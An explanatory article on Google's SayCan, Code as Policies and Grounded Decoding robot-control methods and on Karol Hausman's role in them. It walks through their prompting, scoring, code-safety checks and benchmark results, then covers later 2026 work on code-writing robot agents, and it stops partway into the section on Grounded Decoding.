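# Karol Hausman's co-authorship of Code as Policies and Grounded Decoding

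## SayCan, the system both papers set out to extend

Code as Policies and Grounded Decoding are two methods for controlling a robot with a large language model, an AI model that predicts the next piece of text and can therefore write plans or code. Google's robotics researchers developed both, the second with people at Stanford and Berkeley. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) have the language model write the program that the robot runs. In *Grounded Decoding*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023) have it write a command piece by piece while a second model with access to the scene corrects each choice. Karol Hausman, a co-author of both papers, was then a research scientist at Google. He is now chief executive of Physical Intelligence, which according to The Generalist develops general-purpose AI models for robots.

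Both papers start from SayCan, an earlier Google system that *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues) first described in April 2022. That paper lists its 45 authors alphabetically and gives contact addresses only for Brian Ichter, Fei Xia and Hausman. According to its appendix, Hausman co-led the project, worked on the SayCan method, helped set the research direction, trained some of the robot's skills and shared in the writing. The appendix credits Ichter with starting and leading the algorithm and Xia with leading the version that ran on the robot. Hausman is fifth of eight authors on Code as Policies and tenth of eleven on Grounded Decoding. Author order does not show who did what, so it is safest to read both as joint work.

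### Grounding, affordances and skills

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far, and the probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training on huge amounts of text gives the model a good deal of everyday knowledge, but none of it comes from trying things out. Ichter and Hausman (2022), in *Towards Helpful Robots*, give the example of a user who has spilled a drink and asks for help. The response from GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was to suggest a vacuum cleaner. The response from FLAN, one of Google's own models, was an apology for the spill. A vacuum cleaner is a poor choice for a liquid, and a robot that cannot operate one could not follow the suggestion anyway.

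Both answers lack grounding, which means tying words to what is present in the scene and what the robot can do there. SayCan provides grounding through affordances. The psychologist James J. Gibson used the term for what an environment offers an individual; in SayCan it means what a given robot can do in its current situation. On the TalkRL podcast, Hausman explained the idea with the example of asking a robot for a Coke. The robot can bring one only if it has an arm and a suitable gripper, and if there is a Coke to find.

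The robot has a set of skills, which are short behaviours such as picking up a sponge or driving to the table. Each skill has a controller that moves the robot, a phrase that names the skill, and a score for how likely the skill is to succeed right now. The score comes from a value function, a learned estimate of future reward used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Ahn and colleagues set the reward at 1 if an attempt at the skill succeeds and 0 if it fails. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the expected reward equals the chance of success, so the value function also measures affordance.

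### How SayCan chooses each step

Most applications let a language model generate text freely. SayCan uses the model to score phrases that are already on a list. In front of the user's instruction it places a few-shot prompt, a handful of worked examples that show the form an answer should take, and it then computes how probable each skill phrase is as the next line. The loop runs like this:

1. The language model scores every skill phrase as a next step towards the instruction.
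2. An affordance function, such as a value function, scores every skill for its chance of success from where the robot is now.
3. SayCan multiplies the two scores for each skill.
4. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
5. SayCan adds that skill's phrase to the text and starts again, until "done" comes out on top.

The multiplication rests on a simple assumption. A skill that fails contributes nothing to the task, and a skill that succeeds moves the task forward with the probability that the language model gave it. It follows that

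*chance that a skill advances the task ∝ chance that it is the right skill × chance that it succeeds now.*

In the spilled drink example, suppose the sponge is out of sight and the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3 (all the numbers here are invented). On language alone, the robot would try to grasp a sponge that is not in front of it. But its chance of picking one up is only 0.1, while its chance of finding one is 0.9. The products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot goes to find a sponge. Once it is in front of one, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.7 for language and 0.8 for affordance, which gives the highest product, 0.56, so the robot picks it up. Ahn and colleagues report that the real system responded to a spill with "find a sponge", "pick up the sponge", "bring it to you" and "done", and that the robot carried out the sequence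 in a real kitchen.

Xia told TalkRL that the team had tried letting the model write its plan freely and then matching each line to the nearest skill, but found scoring more stable because matching introduced its own errors. Scoring also lets anyone compare the two scores and see which one caused a bad choice, a benefit that Hausman said he had not foreseen.

SayCan's planning depends heavily on the worked examples in its prompt. Ahn and colleagues ran about 50 instructions through a text-only simulation of the robot. With no worked examples, SayCan produced a correct plan and ended it properly 10% of the time. One example raised this to 64%, and the full set of 17 raised it to 88%.

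### Where the affordance scores came from

Most of the labour went into the skills. Over 11 months, operators used virtual-reality controllers to steer a fleet of 10 robots through 68,000 demonstrations, and the team added 12,000 successful episodes from the robots' own attempts. The team trained the robots' control policies to imitate this data because imitation gave more reliable policies than reinforcement learning at that stage. It trained the value functions with reinforcement learning in a simulator, using image processing to make the simulated scenes look more like the real kitchen.

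Some of these scores are probabilities only in a loose sense. In the main tests, only picking things up used a learned value function, and the team rescaled its raw output. Values of 0.2 or less became 0, values of 0.5 or more became 1, and those in between were scaled linearly, so 0.35 became 0.5. For driving to an object, the team assumed that all locations were already known and used a score based on distance. Putting an object down always scored 1.0, because the team reasoned that language alone was enough to order this step after a pick. "Done" had a fixed score of 0.1, so that the loop would end when nothing else was feasible. These choices are consistent with the method, since SayCan accepts scores from any source, but they mean that the experiments tested a mixture of learned grounding and hand-set rules.

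### The kitchen tests

Ahn and colleagues tested the system in 2022 on a one-armed, wheeled robot in an office kitchen and in the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills. In Google's announcement, *Making robots more helpful with language*, Vanhoucke (2022) called the system the first use of a large language model to plan for a real robot. The language model was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

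The evaluation used 101 instructions. Planning success meant that at least two of three human raters judged the chosen steps right for the instruction, whether or not the robot completed them. Execution success meant that at least two of three raters watching the robot agreed that it had done the task.

| Type of instruction (number) | Planning, mock kitchen | Planning without value function | Execution, mock kitchen | Planning, real kitchen | Execution, real kitchen |
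|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill (15) | 100% | 73% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Vague or unusual nouns (15) | 67% | 53% | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| Vague or unusual verbs (15) | 100% | 87% | 93% | 93% | 73% |
| Every step spelled out (15) | 93% | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
| Varying starting situations (11) | 64% | 18% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
| Crowd-sourced requests (15) | 87% | 67% | 87% | 73% | 60% |
| Long tasks (15) | 73% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
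| All (101) | 84% | 67% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

Without the value function, planning success fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was steepest on instructions that began with the robot in different situations, such as already at the table with the can in its gripper. On these, the system got seven of eleven plans right with the value function and two without it. Removing the value function made no difference when the instruction spelled out every step. We would expect this pattern if the value function supplies information about the robot's situation, though eleven instructions are few. A stronger baseline, also without a value function, let the language model write freely and matched each line to the nearest skill. Its planning success was 74%, which reduces the advantage of grounding to ten points.

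The choice of language model mattered about as much. With the 137-billion-parameter FLAN in place of PaLM, SayCan planned 70% of the instructions correctly and executed 61%. Hausman told TalkRL that the big surprise for him was that a better language model improved the robot's performance with no change to the robot itself. Size alone does not explain the gain, and the benefit of size leveled off. In a comparison without value functions, PaLM planned 38% of the instructions correctly with 8 billion parameters, 72% with 62 billion and 74% with 540 billion. Some language model was clearly necessary, because the robot's learned controller completed none of the 101 instructions when the team fed them to it whole.

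Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores. On long tasks, the model tended to output "done" too early, after the robot had brought one object but not the second. It also handled negation poorly, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Having the model write a short explanation before the plan helped with negation, but the evidence is a few successful examples.

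The robot also failed to carry out some correct plans. In the real kitchen, this happened with about one instruction in five. Planning success was only three points lower there than in the mock kitchen, but execution success was fourteen points lower. The robot did worse with drawers. After the team added skills for opening, closing and filling them, SayCan planned all 21 test runs correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them. It often failed to open the drawer wide enough or to shut it completely.

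### What SayCan could not do

SayCan had no direct way to detect that a step had failed. It added "pick up the sponge" to the text whether or not the sponge was in the gripper, and the language model scored the next step as if the previous one had succeeded. The affordance scores reflected the robot's new situation, but the language model received no information about what had gone wrong. Hausman also co-authored a follow-up, *Inner Monologue*, in which Huang, Xia and colleagues added feedback to the text the model read, including reports of success or failure, descriptions of the scene and answers from people. They found that robots completed significantly more instructions with this feedback.

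Another weakness is that SayCan has to run the language model over every phrase on its list at every step. This was tolerable for the kitchen robot, which Xia told TalkRL took about 3 seconds to choose a step and about 30 to carry it out. But Huang and colleagues point out in the Grounded Decoding paper that the approach scales badly when the parts of a command can be combined freely. Twenty objects give 380 versions of "pick up X and place it on Y" (20 choices for X times 19 for Y), and a hundred give 9,900.

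Adding an entry to SayCan's list of skills takes only a phrase, an affordance score and an example in the prompt. Producing the skill itself is harder, and Hausman called low-level skills "the bottleneck for the entire system". Liang and colleagues argue that planners of this kind only shift the need for data to skill training, because each new skill requires new data and retraining. That claim is slightly too strong for SayCan, which also accepts scripted skills and used one for putting objects down, though an engineer has to write each script.

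Some requests do not fit a list of skills. Liang and colleagues give the example of asking a robot to move a Coke can a bit to the right. A planner like SayCan would break this into picking up the can, moving it a bit to the right and putting it down, but the middle step works only if the robot already has a skill for it. A longer list would help there, at least in principle. It would help less with an instruction such as putting the apple down when an orange comes into view, because the robot has to keep checking its camera while it moves and act on what it detects. SayCan's language model chooses which skill to run but cannot influence the movement until that skill has ended.

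## How Code as Policies turns an instruction into a robot program

To move the Coke can a bit to the right, SayCan would need a skill for that movement. Liang and colleagues instead have the language model write a short program in the programming language Python. This is the program from their paper, with explanatory comments added after the # signs:

```python
while not obj_in_gripper("coke can"):        # until the can is in the gripper,
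    robot.move_gripper_to("coke can")        # keep moving the gripper to it
robot.close_gripper()                        # grasp the can
pos = robot.gripper.position                 # read the gripper's position
robot.move_gripper(pos.x, pos.y+0.1, pos.z)  # move 0.1 to the right
robot.open_gripper()                         # let go
```

The program builds this movement from smaller functions that the robot already has, such as closing the gripper, so nobody has to train or script a skill for it. The model sets the distance. The paper's tabletop examples use metres, and if this one does too, "a bit" means ten centimetres.

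Liang and colleagues use "language model program" for any program that a language model writes and a system then runs. In robotics, a policy is a rule that turns what a robot perceives into what it does. Here the generated code is the policy, hence the method's name. Unlike SayCan, Code as Policies lets the model generate text freely. Python can run the result directly, so it doesn't have to be matched to a list.

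The model was Codex, from a family of OpenAI models trained to write code. Liang and colleagues used the version called code-davinci-002 for all their examples and experiments unless they state otherwise. On the project's website, they attribute the long pauses in their videos mostly to waiting for OpenAI's servers. Some press accounts name Google's PaLM instead. Guinness, in *Google is testing a new robot that can program itself*, described the system as a model developed from PaLM, and ForkLog's *Google teaches a robot to program itself* called it "built on PaLM". The confusion may come from Google's announcement, *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, in which Liang and Zeng (2022) mention PaLM as an example of a model that can write code and present the work as an extension of "PaLM-SayCan", but do not name Codex.

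### The prompt

Codex had no special training for these robots. It gets the information it needs from a few-shot prompt of hints and examples. The hints show the model which functions it can use. Most of them are import lines, which make functions from elsewhere available to a Python program. Each example pairs an instruction with code that carries it out. The instruction is written as a comment, a line that Python ignores but the model reads. A new instruction goes at the end of the prompt as another comment, and the model continues the text with code.

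One of the paper's tabletop prompts has two examples. Its hints import `get_pos`, which returns an object's position, and `put_first_on_second`, which puts an object on another object or at a given position. One example puts a gray block on a gray bowl. The other moves a purple bowl toward the left by subtracting 0.3 from its horizontal coordinate. Told to move the red block "a bit to the right", the model added 0.1 to the block's horizontal coordinate. It reversed the direction and shortened the distance, although neither example moved anything to the right or used the words "a bit".

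In the tabletop prompts, each instruction follows a list of the names of the objects in the scene. The model does not see an image of the objects. The program gets their positions only when it runs and calls `get_pos`, so it can use a block's current position even if someone has moved the block since the model wrote the code.

The system can also add each instruction and the resulting code to the prompt, so that a later command such as "undo the last action" can refer to them. However, according to the notes for Hugging Face's *Code as Policies Tabletop Manipulation Interactive Demo*, a public simulation of the system, the model may start to ignore the earliest examples after ten or more instructions in a row.

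The examples also have to resemble the request in their level of abstraction. On Twitter, someone asked Jacky Liang, the paper's first author, about the system's trouble with building complex structures from blocks. Liang replied that such tasks are a couple of levels above the prompt's examples and should be possible, but probably need better prompting (InfoQ, 2022). An example that puts one block on another shows the model how to place a block, but not how to decide where the blocks of a house should go.

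### What ordinary code adds

Unlike SayCan's language model, a program can keep responding to the robot's sensors while the robot moves. For "move rightwards until you see the apple", the model writes a loop that keeps the robot moving right as long as the object detector has not found an apple. Python runs the loop, so the language model isn't queried again at each step. The model can also write loops without an example to copy. The two-example prompt above contains no loops, but the model wrote one for an instruction to move a red block right in 5 cm steps while it was to the left of a blue bowl. The code looks up both positions again after each move.

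The program receives this feedback, but the model that wrote it gets no signal if the loop is wrong. In Last Week in AI's *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, Liang lists this lack of feedback among the method's limitations and suggests that models that can interpret video might one day describe what the robot is doing wrong.

Generating code also reduces arithmetic errors. Language models often make mistakes when they calculate with coordinates in prose. In a program, the model only has to write the formula, and Python does the calculation, though the model may still choose the wrong formula. The program can also use common libraries, such as NumPy for numerical work and Shapely for geometric shapes. To find the point closest to a given one, for instance, the model writes a line that uses NumPy to compute all the distances and pick the smallest.

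The model also has to translate vague words into numbers. The paper follows the apple instruction with "do it again but faster, to the left, and with a banana". The model replaced the apple with a banana and changed the sideways velocity from 0.1 to −0.2, which doubles the speed and reverses the direction. Liang and colleagues call this behavioral commonsense. Doubling the speed is a reasonable reading of "faster", but the model generates the number from text alone, with no information about whether 0.2 is a safe speed in that room.

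The robot can answer questions in the same way, through the `say` function. When asked why it had stopped moving, it replied that it had seen a banana. The model based this answer on the earlier code in the prompt, so it would presumably have given the same answer if the detector had mistaken a lemon for a banana.

### Stacking blocks in the empty bowl

Some instructions call for a function that does not exist yet. Liang and colleagues let the model use such a function anyway and then ask it to write the function, a method they call hierarchical code generation. Their example is "stack the blocks in the empty bowl". The team's demo code on Hugging Face shows the order of events:

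1. The model writes a main program. It calls `parse_obj` to find the empty bowl and again to find the blocks, puts the results in one list with the bowl first, and passes the list to `stack_objs_in_order`.
2. The system turns this code into an abstract syntax tree, a map of the code's structure that includes every function call. It checks whether each function exists and finds that `stack_objs_in_order` does not.
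3. The system sends the missing function's name and inputs to the model, with a prompt made for writing functions. The model writes a loop that uses `put_first_on_second` to put each object in the list on the one before it.
4. The system searches the new function for gaps in the same way. Apart from `put_first_on_second`, the function calls only two that are built into Python, so nothing is missing.
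5. Python runs the main program.

`parse_obj` is itself a language model program, with a prompt specialized for identifying objects. When the main program calls it with the phrase "blocks", the language model writes more code, which returns a list of names. Suppose the two calls return a green bowl and then a red, a blue and a yellow block. Because the main program put the bowl first in the list, the loop puts the red block in the green bowl, the blue block on the red one and the yellow block on the blue one.

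In the demo code, the prompt for step 3 does not include the user's instruction. The model must infer the function's purpose from its name and inputs, so a descriptive name like `stack_objs_in_order` also serves as the specification. The example also requires `parse_obj` to identify the empty bowl. The public demo does not support instructions about "empty bowls" because it gets object positions directly from the simulator and has no vision model to judge appearances.

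The search can go deeper than it does here. In another of the paper's examples, the user asks for blocks with an area bigger than 0.2, and `parse_obj` produces code that calls a missing function for filtering objects by area. The model writes that function, which calls another missing function that computes one object's area. The model writes this one too, using the existing function `get_obj_bbox_xyxy`. The prompt doesn't explain what that function returns, but the model correctly infers from the name that it gives the corners of a box around the object, and multiplies the box's width by its height.

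With this method, the examples in a prompt can be rough sketches because the model fills in the details later. The system can also keep the new functions for later instructions. Liang points out in Last Week in AI that most of the code in a model's training data consists of functions that call other functions, so code with the same structure is more likely to be correct. Splitting the work between several prompts also helps, because a language model tends to do better when its prompt covers one type of task. The tabletop robot used five prompts, one each for interpreting commands, naming objects, finding positions, answering questions and writing functions.

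### What people still supply

People supply the lowest-level functions. In the real tabletop setup, `put_first_on_second` was a script that lowered a suction gripper onto an object until it made contact, switched on the suction and released the object at the target in the same way. A trained model could also fill this role, and Liang and colleagues give the example of CLIPort, a pick-and-place model that follows language commands. Developers still provide such functions. In *Task orchestration*, Google's guide to its Gemini Robotics ER 2 model, the model places a blue block in an orange bowl through a custom robot interface.

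People also choose the object detectors. The team used existing ones that search an image for whatever a phrase describes: ViLD in the kitchen, and MDETR for the tabletop and for a robot that drew on a whiteboard. A depth camera then supplied the third dimension. MDETR found blocks more reliably when the team called them "square". According to the appendix of Code as Policies, people also specified in advance which objects were available. On the real table, each object had to be unique because the system had no good way to keep track of identical ones.

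Liang and colleagues stress that the examples in the prompt must not contain bugs, because errors there lead to unreliable code. The examples must also use names consistently. If `point` is a NumPy array in one example and a Shapely shape in another, the prompt leaves it unclear which type to use. Adding `_np` to the name of every NumPy array helps. The team tried having a language model correct faulty code, but it did not always fix the mistake and sometimes changed what the function did, so they left this step out of their experiments.

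The team's own prompts did not fully meet this standard. In the published prompt for `parse_obj`, one example gives "blue block" as the answer for "the sky colored block", although the scene's object list contains no blue block. The model still wrote correct code for finding the leftmost block with this prompt, so one error in a prompt does not always lead to incorrect code.

### The check before a program runs

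Before running generated code, the system checks it for three things that could let a program reach beyond the functions it is supposed to use. The code may not contain import statements, which could load other software, or use special variables whose names begin with two underscores, some of which give access to Python's inner workings. It also may not call `exec` or `eval`, which run text as code and could be used to get around the other two rules. If the code passes, the system runs it with access to the robot functions the team has provided.

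The version in the demo is cruder. It rejects any program whose text contains two consecutive underscores or "import", even within a word such as "important". It also replaces `exec` and `eval` with functions that do nothing. Python's other built-in functions remain available, including the one that opens files.

These rules restrict the form of the code, not the movement it produces. The loop that moves the robot right until it detects an apple passes the check, but if there is no apple, nothing in the code stops the robot. The Coke can program would also pass if the model had written 10 instead of 0.1. The functions that the code calls may not prevent accidents either. The demo's pick-and-place function does not check for collisions, and according to its notes, placing an object on a crowded table may cause one.

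When Liang and Zeng announced the work in November 2022, they warned that generated code "may result in unintended behaviors with physical hardware" unless someone checks each program by hand. They proposed safety checks that limit the control primitives, the ready-made functions that move the robot. In an article about the announcement, Guinness suggested that a robot might spin very fast with its arm extended and hit someone nearby. A speed limit inside the turning function would slow the robot down, whatever number the model wrote. But a slow turn with the arm extended could still hit someone, even if each movement is harmless on its own. Liang and Zeng wrote that more work was needed to make new combinations of primitives as safe as the individual primitives. In Last Week in AI, Liang said that people were unlikely to trust such systems in real products until researchers could reliably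 test and limit what the language model writes.

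## What Code as Policies achieved and what it depended on

Liang and colleagues ran Code as Policies on real robots but scored it only in simulation. One type of arm drew shapes on a whiteboard and moved objects around a table, and a wheeled robot worked in an office kitchen. One command told the kitchen robot to keep driving in a 1.5-metre square around a barstool until it saw a banana. The team published videos of these runs but no success rates, because open-ended tasks are hard to evaluate and there were no comparable systems to test against. They said inaccurate object detection could explain many of the real-world failures. Code as Policies therefore has no real-world success rate to compare with SayCan's 60% execution success in a real kitchen.

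### The simulated table-top test

In the simulation, an arm rearranged blocks and bowls in ten colors each. The team used 14 kinds of instruction, of which eight were familiar, meaning they could appear in a prompt or in training data, and six were new. The team divided the details of the instructions the same way, so that blue blocks and the top left corner were familiar, for example, while pink blocks and the bottom right corner were new. The team ran 50 trials of each kind of instruction in each condition.

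The team compared Code as Policies with two baselines. One was CLIPort, which they trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and the other was a language model that planned in plain language instead of code. The prompts for Code as Policies contained one worked example per familiar task.

| Instructions and details | Type of task | CLIPort, stopped by the simulator | CLIPort alone | Planner | Code as Policies |
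|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | Multi-step | 79% | 18% | 86% | 97% |
| Both familiar | Spatial | 97% | 57% | – | 89% |
| New details | Multi-step | 37% | 9% | 88% | 98% |
| New details | Spatial | 0% | 0% | – | 73% |
| Both new | Multi-step | 0% | 0% | 64% | 80% |
| Both new | Spatial | 1% | 0% | – | 62% |

CLIPort outperformed Code as Policies only on familiar spatial tasks, scoring 97% against 89%. The 97% relied on the simulator stopping CLIPort as soon as the task was complete, because CLIPort cannot detect completion itself. When it ran for ten actions instead, its score fell to 57%.

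Code as Policies also had help from a scripted detector, which gave it the name and position of every object, whereas CLIPort had to work from images. The test therefore left out the detection errors that caused trouble on the real robots. "New" meant something different for each system, too. CLIPort had never trained on a pink block. The prompts for Code as Policies did not mention one either, but Codex must have seen the word "pink" many times in its training data. CLIPort's sharp drop in performance on new instructions is good evidence for using a pretrained language model, but weaker evidence for the value of code.

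The planner is a better comparison for that, because it also used a language model. On new multi-step tasks it scored 64% against 80% for Code as Policies, but these averages cover only three kinds of instruction, and a different mix could have favored the planner. Code as Policies did much better at putting the blocks in different corners (98% against 60%) and at stacking them in a given place (82% against 40%). The planner did much better at putting blocks in bowls of a different color (92% against 60%). Code may not help much with that task, because it requires only a list of which block goes in which bowl, without coordinates.

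The planner has no scores for spatial tasks because Liang and colleagues considered it unsuited to problems that need precise numbers. On the new spatial tasks, Code as Policies scored 90% on arranging the blocks in a diagonal line, 58% on putting a block in the corner farthest from a bowl, and only 38% on placing a block "a lot" to one side of a bowl. The prompts could include "a little" but not "a lot". This last task was the only one in the test that required the model to turn a vague amount into a distance, an ability the team's demonstrations emphasized. The score doesn't show whether the model chose a bad distance or made some other mistake, and it depends on what the testers counted as "a lot".

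### The coding tests

Liang and colleagues also tested the code without a robot. The results help separate the parts of the method, though they are now mainly of historical interest because coding agents in 2026 can write entire physics simulations.

The clearest result in Code as Policies was that the model did arithmetic more accurately when it wrote code. The team gave the model the positions of blocks and bowls as text and asked 51 questions, such as which block was closest to the blue bowl or where to put three evenly spaced points between two bowls. The model got 35% right when it answered directly, 58% when it reasoned step by step in prose, and 98% when it wrote code. For questions that asked for positions, which had to be correct to within a centimetre, the scores were 30%, 48% and 100%. Step-by-step prose was good enough to work out which object was further right, but it failed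 on precise calculations with several steps.

Code as Policies tested hierarchical code generation on RoboCodeGen, a set of 37 problems the team created. Each problem asked for a function, such as one that checks whether one box lies inside another, and the team ran the result against human-written tests. The best Codex model passed 81% when it wrote each function in one piece and 95% with the hierarchical method, a gain of five problems. A 175-billion-parameter text model from OpenAI improved from 68% to 84%. The two weakest models each gained one problem, so the method seems to require a model that already codes fairly well.

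The paper's abstract highlights a third result, a 39.8% success rate for a single randomly sampled program on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems. The same Codex model scored 34.9% with no prompt, 36.6% with a prompt of two ordinary examples, and 39.8% when one of those examples called a function that had not yet been defined. About a third of the gain therefore came from having any prompt.

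The hierarchical procedure itself can explain only a little of the rest. It was used on 6.5% of the problems, where it raised success from 44% to 56%. If those rates apply to the headline figure, it added about 0.8 percentage points (6.5% of the 12-point gain). The remaining 2.4 points may reflect chance or some other effect of the changed example. The score for the model's most probable program is more relevant to a robot, because the robot has no tests for choosing among several programs. On that measure, the hierarchical prompt scored 53.0% and the ordinary prompt 50.6%.

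### The missing estimate of success

Liang and colleagues list several limits. A program can respond only to what the detectors can detect, and no vision model at the time could recognize that a robot's path was "bumpy" or should be "more C-shaped". The program is also limited to the available primitives, and making more than a few of their settings adjustable overcrowds the prompt. Requests that are much longer or more complex than the examples tend to fail.

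Code as Policies assumes that every instruction is feasible, which is its most important limit in comparison with SayCan. It has no counterpart to SayCan's affordance score. If someone asks for a Coke and there is none, a low score can stop SayCan's robot from trying to pick one up. A Code as Policies program would start anyway and keep trying until something caused an error.

A program can contain its own checks. The kitchen robot had a function for checking whether a given object was visible, and the model's program could have called it before the robot reached for the can. But the model has to write that check, and seeing a can doesn't guarantee that the robot can grasp it. That information is useful, since SayCan planned worse without its value function. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance whether a program will be correct, which helps explain why the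 Google announcement warned against running unchecked programs.

### Taking away the hand-made functions

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the success was due to the language model and how much to the people who wrote its functions. They tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks that ranged from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms. Each model made 100 attempts per task in each condition.

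The easiest condition gave the models high-level functions, such as one that returns a good grasp for a named object, together with exact information from the simulator. The second condition kept the functions but replaced the exact information with real vision software. The third removed the high-level functions, so to grasp a cube, the model had to find the cube's outline in an image, choose among possible grasps, convert the chosen one to the robot's coordinates and call a solver for the joint angles. The hardest condition also removed the examples of how to use these low-level functions.

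Average success fell at every step. The step that removed the high-level functions also added usage examples, which helped almost all the models, so the functions probably mattered more than the comparison suggests.

Fu and colleagues criticize the original Code as Policies for relying on functions that people had tuned, but they mistakenly cite `stack_objs_in_order`, which the 2022 paper shows the language model writing. The criticism does apply to `put_first_on_second`, the pick-and-place script that `stack_objs_in_order` calls. The model decided which objects to stack and in what order, but did not have to work out how to hold them.

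Programs written by people succeeded 88.5% of the time. No model matched this in a single attempt with the low-level functions, but the people ran and corrected their code until it was reliable. They were seven of the paper's authors, all with at least two years' experience of programming robots, and they took a few hours for simple tasks and two to three weeks for each of the hardest. Their score is best read as an estimate of what the functions make possible.

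Most of the models also did better when they were given the program's printed output and error messages and could try again. Adding raw camera images made the results worse than text alone, but they improved when a vision-language model described what had changed in the scene. With this feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level functions than it had in a single attempt with high-level ones.

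Fu and colleagues built on this with CaP-Agent0, a system that combines several candidate programs at each turn and has a library of nine functions drawn from the models' own successful programs. Liang and colleagues had proposed that generated functions could accumulate in this way. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. In a separate test, where a simulated robot had to find and pick up a radio, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 14 of 25 trials and the human program in 9. The robot often lost sight of the radio when it drove too close, and CaP-Agent0 could back the robot up for a better view.

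### Coding agents in late 2026

The more capable models that have since replaced those in CaP-X need fewer ready-made functions. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models no object detector, grasp planner or depth camera. The model had to pick out points in ordinary camera images, use geometry tools to estimate their 3D positions, and decide where to grip. It could run code, look at the result and revise its approach. The interface still planned the arm's path and calculated its joint angles.

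Nine combinations of a model and its supporting software made 675 attempts at 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Their success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI (a current OpenAI coding tool that shares its name with the 2022 model), solved 22 of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Each task started from the same arrangement of objects every time, so the scores do not measure performance on new arrangements. In some failures, the arm made every movement the model had specified, but the object slipped or ended up in the wrong place.

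Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Embodied First Exam*, using 456 simulated tasks and excluding those that they judged easy or that a weaker model had already solved. GPT-6 Astra was again the best agent tested, but it solved only 34% of the tasks when it had to rely on the robot's sensors and usually could not start again. The team also ran 391 of the tasks with full access to the simulator. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of these with full access and 30% with the sensors.

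The team then looked for the cause of this gap. In new runs on the same 391 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 28% with sensors alone. Giving it only the exact state of every object raised this to 45%, allowing only unlimited resets raised it to 53%, and doing both raised it to 68%. Resets helped with steps that needed precision, such as fitting parts together, but exact positions hardly did. These findings matter for the 2022 results because the scripted detector in the table-top test supplied exact positions that a robot would not normally have. A real robot doesn't get unlimited resets either, because someone has to put the objects back and some mistakes are permanent.

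In this test, the agents could either write a program or command each movement directly. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent classify a sample of attempts. The agents used direct control in 61% of attempts when they had only sensors and the simulation paused while they reasoned. They wrote programs in 82% of attempts with full access to the simulator, and in 97% when the simulation kept running. The agents seem to have favored programs most when they already knew the state of the scene or had no time to deliberate between movements.

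*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared the two ways of working. With some human guidance, a programming agent wrote tools that each carried out a complete action, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. A second agent then chose a tool, looked at the result and chose again. Across five simulated tasks and four models, the success rate was 53% with these tools and 18% when the robot's fingertips were commanded one movement at a time.

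For two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the team also tried an approach closer to the original Code as Policies, in which the model wrote a program in advance with the same tools and the program ran without consulting it again. These programs succeeded in 24% of trials, compared with 56% when the model decided what to do after every action. Much of the difference comes from a block-swapping task, in which the advance programs succeeded in one of ten trials and the step-by-step approach in nine. Without that task, the gap shrinks from 32 percentage points to 20, with only 40 trials left for each method. The remaining gap still points to a weakness in the 2022 design, which gives the model no chance to change the plan once the program is running.

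Code policies still depend partly on human-written functions, particularly for robot hands with several fingers. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra write all the code for picking up a soft toy with such a hand. The code failed, even after the model had summarized its mistakes and a person had given it a hint. The same robot picked up the toy in every trial with grasping scripts written by people. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a paper on code policies for physical robots, notes more generally that what a code policy can do depends partly on the interfaces it can call.

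### Using code to train π0.5

Vision-language-action models, such as π0.5 from Hausman's company Physical Intelligence, are a different kind of robot controller. They learn to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, and they need many demonstrations to do so. Liang and colleagues had presented code as a way to avoid collecting demonstrations, but code that works reliably in a simulator can also generate them for training these models.

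Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tried this in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* by having a language model write programs for two tasks with a simulated gift box. In one, two arms had to remove the lid without disturbing the box. In the other, they had to open the box and move a particular block to a tray. The programs could read the exact positions of the objects and the forces on them, and they succeeded from 96.7% of 2,048 starting arrangements. The researchers selected 1,000 successful runs and used them to train π0.5, which received only camera images and readings from the robot's own joints.

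Before this training, π0.5 never completed either task, and afterwards it succeeded 53% of the time. It did about as well (55%) when the objects' positions, appearance and physical properties differed from those in training. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same success rate when it controlled the robot step by step, but took about 29 minutes per task, compared with about two for π0.5.

All of this happened in simulation, on two tasks that already had a reliable program. That is a serious restriction, because Aggarwal and Welleck also tested three leading models on 25 harder tasks, using only the information a real robot would have, and none of the models completed any of them. But when a program does work, the exact positions it relies on are needed only during training, and the robot that learns from it can use its cameras instead.

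## Grounded Decoding, which checks each word against the scene

Code as Policies dropped SayCan's list of skills, and with it the estimate of whether a step would succeed. Grounded Decoding also works without the list, but it keeps the estimate. The language model writes a command such as "pick up the yellow block and place it on the green bowl". At every token, a grounding function scores how well the command so far fits the scene, the robot or a rule. A separate controller then carries out the finished command.

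### Choosing the next word

Huang and colleagues give each possible next token this score, where the bar means "given":

*score = p(token | instruction, text so far) × g(text so far plus the token | scene)*

Here *p* is the language model's probability, which comes from text alone, and *g* is the grounding function, which has access to the scene but not to the instruction. The simplest version uses greedy search, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring token to the command until it reaches a token that ends the command, such as a period. The robot carries out the command, and the system starts on the next one.

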